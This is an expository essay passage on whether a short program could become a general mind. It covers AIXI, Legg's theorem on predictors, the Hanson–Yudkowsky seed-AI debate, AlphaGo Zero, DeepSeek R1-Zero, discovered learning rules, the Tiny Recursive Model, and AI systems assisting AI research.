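Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action with an agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every program that fits its history as a possible description of the world, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, assuming it will choose later actions the same way.

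The definition of AIXI fits on one line of mathematics, and Hutter thinks there are strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter weakened that claim by showing that some choices of programming language can make AIXI behave badly. For example, it may stick to a fixed routine because it predicts that any departure will end all reward.

AIXI is also uncomputable, so Hutter designed a limited version, AIXI*tl*. It considers every program of up to *l* bits that runs for up to *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* uses only programs proven never to overestimate, and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. This takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹. Hutter mentions another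 method that removes the 2ˡ factor but adds an even larger fixed number of steps at the start.

These results show that a general learner can have a very short description, which answers one version of the question. AIXI*tl* is a program that one could write, but like the short program that prints every string, it needs so much time that its shortness is useless.

Hutter rejects the common view that intelligence can't be condensed into a few formulas, but he concedes that a practical system should start with special-purpose methods, probably many of them. He also raises a more serious worry, that evolution performed an enormous amount of computation and may have stored results in our genes that no short algorithm could find again in a reasonable time. If so, engineers could copy that information from genes or brains, but they could not derive an efficient mind from a simple definition.

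### Legg's theorem

Perhaps a less ambitious learner could be short, fast and still very general. Shane Legg, a student of Hutter's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, studied part of this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). He considers programs that guess the next bit of a sequence. A predictor "learns" a sequence if, after a finite number of mistakes, it is always right. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

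He proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of algorithmic complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n* bits, minus a constant. The proof adds a count of bits to Putnam's argument:

1. Take any predictor, and let its shortest program have *m* bits.
2. Write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of its guess. This needs only a few extra instructions, so its length is *m* plus a constant.
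3. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, so it has not learned it.
4. If the predictor learns everything up to complexity *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*. Therefore *m* plus the constant is greater than *n*.

The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of little more than *n* bits that learns all these sequences. Most of those bits store a single number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed past the end of the data seen so far, then bases its prediction on one whose output matches the data. No general procedure can calculate the number, so although this predictor exists, nobody knows how to write it for large *n*.

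The theorem does not rule out a short learning program becoming a general mind, because it concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and a general mind doesn't need to do that. The theorem does apply to a language model's training program, so some short program can generate text that the model will never learn to predict. But a model would rarely encounter text built to defeat its particular way of learning.

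Legg found an important exception. If some program prints the *n*th bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*, then one small, fixed predictor can learn the sequence, however complex it is. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and uses the first one, in a fixed order, that fits the data to predict the next bit. Eventually it settles on a program that is right. Only sequences that take an extremely long time to compute require a complex predictor.

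Rule 30's centre column is well within this exception, because its *n*th cell takes only about *n*² updates. If the shortest program for the column has 200 bits, the small predictor can't find it until it has seen 200 cells, and by then a single prediction may take up to 10¹²¹ steps. So the theorem allows a short program to learn anything that a real process could plausibly generate, but the proof relies on a search no computer could finish.

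Short predictors can also quickly learn things with long descriptions if the data contain them. If a block of a billion random bits repeats forever, the sequence has an algorithmic complexity of about a billion bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will predict it perfectly after seeing the block a few times. Legg uses a similar example to show that a predictor can be far simpler than what it learns. Language models do the same on a large scale, since their training text already contains most of what they need.

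Legg also concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is how language models came about. His reason is that, for any standard system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. He puts the level at around 1,000 bits. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see no hope of an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

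### The dispute over a seed AI

Theorems about all possible sequences give little evidence about whether a well-designed small program could become a mind in our world. Yudkowsky once hoped to write such a program, a "seed AI" that would improve its own design, use the improved design to find further improvements, and continue until it far exceeded its makers. In 2006 the institute that later became MIRI said on its website that it was seeking funding to build one.

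The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about the idea in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later exchanges. "Foom" is their word for one AI system going from unremarkable to overwhelmingly capable in weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky bases his case on the power of good design. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Evolution never selected our ancestors for physics or chemistry, yet the same brain can do both, so he expected a well-designed mind to master many fields without separate preparation for each. In 2011 he guessed that about ten important insights stood between the AI of the time and human-level AI. He also thought that, with the right program, a desktop computer from 2008,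 or perhaps even 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind.

Even so, he never expected a seed to be simple in Wolfram's sense. His 2007 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* argues that intelligence comes from a complex set of principles working together, not from one simple principle. During the debate he also criticized researchers who hoped that neural networks or simulated evolution would produce intelligence without anyone understanding how. His seed would be a small program compared with a brain, but its designers would have to know exactly what they were doing.

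Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team tried to use each improved tool to make better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubts that Engelbart lacked a few key ideas. He thinks effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process fed back on itself too weakly, because a better mouse helps its designers a little but doesn't make them more intelligent.

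Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. He argued that ability depends mostly on the accumulated knowledge that people have learned and passed on. He thought that if someone improved the brains of a few humans and left them alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we would have our society's knowledge. This led him to admire Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance, because a program that stores the sentence "Bob is an engineer" need not understand anything about Bob or engineers.

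### AlphaGo Zero and after

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as strong support for his side, because the program played better without using any of the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, while the real world contains facts that a learner has to collect. He thought anyone who relied on that reply for reassurance should write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

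Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like sorting or linear regression. Such tools often beat people at particular tasks. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he expected that any system able to do most of the jobs in an economy would also be a complicated combination. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

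AlphaGo Zero's success fits the experiments described earlier. The rules of Go are short, allow unlimited practice, and give every finished game an exact score. When all three conditions hold, a short program can become a superhuman player, given a great deal of computation. When they don't, the learner usually needs help from people. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating human games. Self-play also can't teach a program facts about the world outside the game, such as the boiling point of mercury.

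Language models have since given each man some support. One fairly simple architecture handles law, chemistry and poetry without a separate module for each, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to the complicated combinations Hanson had in mind. But training the models took enormous computers and a large part of everything people have written. Hanson had stressed the importance of both content and hardware, which Yudkowsky had played down. Hanson was wrong about how systems would acquire the content, since the successful ones learned it from ordinary text and not from Cyc's database. Nobody has come close to running a human-level mind on a desktop from 2008, though perhaps only because nobody has found the right program.

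A later experiment combined training on human text with learning by trial and reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trying problems in mathematics and programming and receiving a reward for correct answers, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. It developed useful habits such as checking its own work. The method resembled AlphaGo Zero's, applied to a much broader field. R1-Zero, however, started from a model with 671 billion weights, and it could learn without examples of reasoning because that model had already learned from human text in a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens.

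### Learning rules found by machine

People wrote all these training methods. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its network to earn more reward, and researchers have spent decades devising formulas for that adjustment. If a search could find better methods, the designer's contribution might shrink further.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a second network to compute the adjustment. As agents learned in toy environments, the method gradually changed the second network so that agents trained with it would earn more reward. The resulting rule included its own substitute for the "value function", the estimate of future reward that most human-made formulas use. The rule also worked on Atari games, which are much more complicated, though it did not yet match the best formulas.

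In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe a second network that uses an agent's experience to set targets for what the agent should do and predict next time. The agent then moves towards those targets. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog post about the work, the discovered learning rule scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari games, higher than earlier human-designed rules. This score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on collections of games that were not used to discover it.

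This is good evidence that a search can find a general learning method that nobody wrote down. It is weaker evidence for simple seeds, because the rule is a trained network, not a short formula, and the search for it used many agents learning many games, each with a score that a person had defined. The agents that use the rule still learn one game at a time. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future, and will improve with more data and computing power. If so, the search replaces human ingenuity with large amounts of data and computing power.

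### A network with seven million weights

Another way to test small starts is to keep the trained network small too. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has at most seven million weights, about 1/140,000 as many as Kimi K2. Like some of the neural cellular automata described earlier, it solves ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

The network makes up for its small size by running many times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, the model keeps the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It first revises the notes several times, using all three, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats both steps up to 16 times, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. The same network does all of the revising, much as a cellular automaton applies one rule at every step.

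The model solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC's first version and 8% in the harder second version. It improved on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two separate networks and 27 million weights. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the earlier model scored 40.3% on the first version and beat many commercial language models. But by 2026 the best large models solved nearly all the puzzles in that version.

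The small model is impressive for its size, and its results show that repeated computation can replace many weights on some problems. But it can only solve puzzles. It never learned a language, and it trains in advance on the example grids of the puzzles it will face, so a new puzzle requires more training. The large models solve the same puzzles with networks that also translate, write programs and answer questions about history. Nobody has shown that seven million weights could store even the vocabulary and facts these tasks require. A network of that size might still be large enough for a general ability to reason, with the facts stored elsewhere, but solving half the puzzles in one collection is weak evidence for that.

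### AI systems that help to build AI

The self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Hanson debated has begun in a limited form. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, each reported how much of the research for building new AI systems is now done by their existing ones. Both companies made their own measurements and have an interest in the result, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

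These reports bear on whether AI can speed up its own development, but they provide very little evidence about whether a mind can grow from a simple start. The systems doing the research are among the largest that anyone has trained. They learned from human writing, including decades of published AI research, and they work with software and data centres that people built, so neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky would call such a system a small seed. Hanson could reasonably describe them as Engelbart's team with far better tools, and Yudkowsky could reply that this time the tools are improving the thinking itself.

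AI researchers might one day find a short program that learns as much as a language model from a thousandth of the text. A child manages with even less, but starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Such a program would be the best evidence yet that the core of intelligence is simple. It would not show that simple programs easily become minds, because finding it would have taken trillions of words and some of the largest computers ever built.
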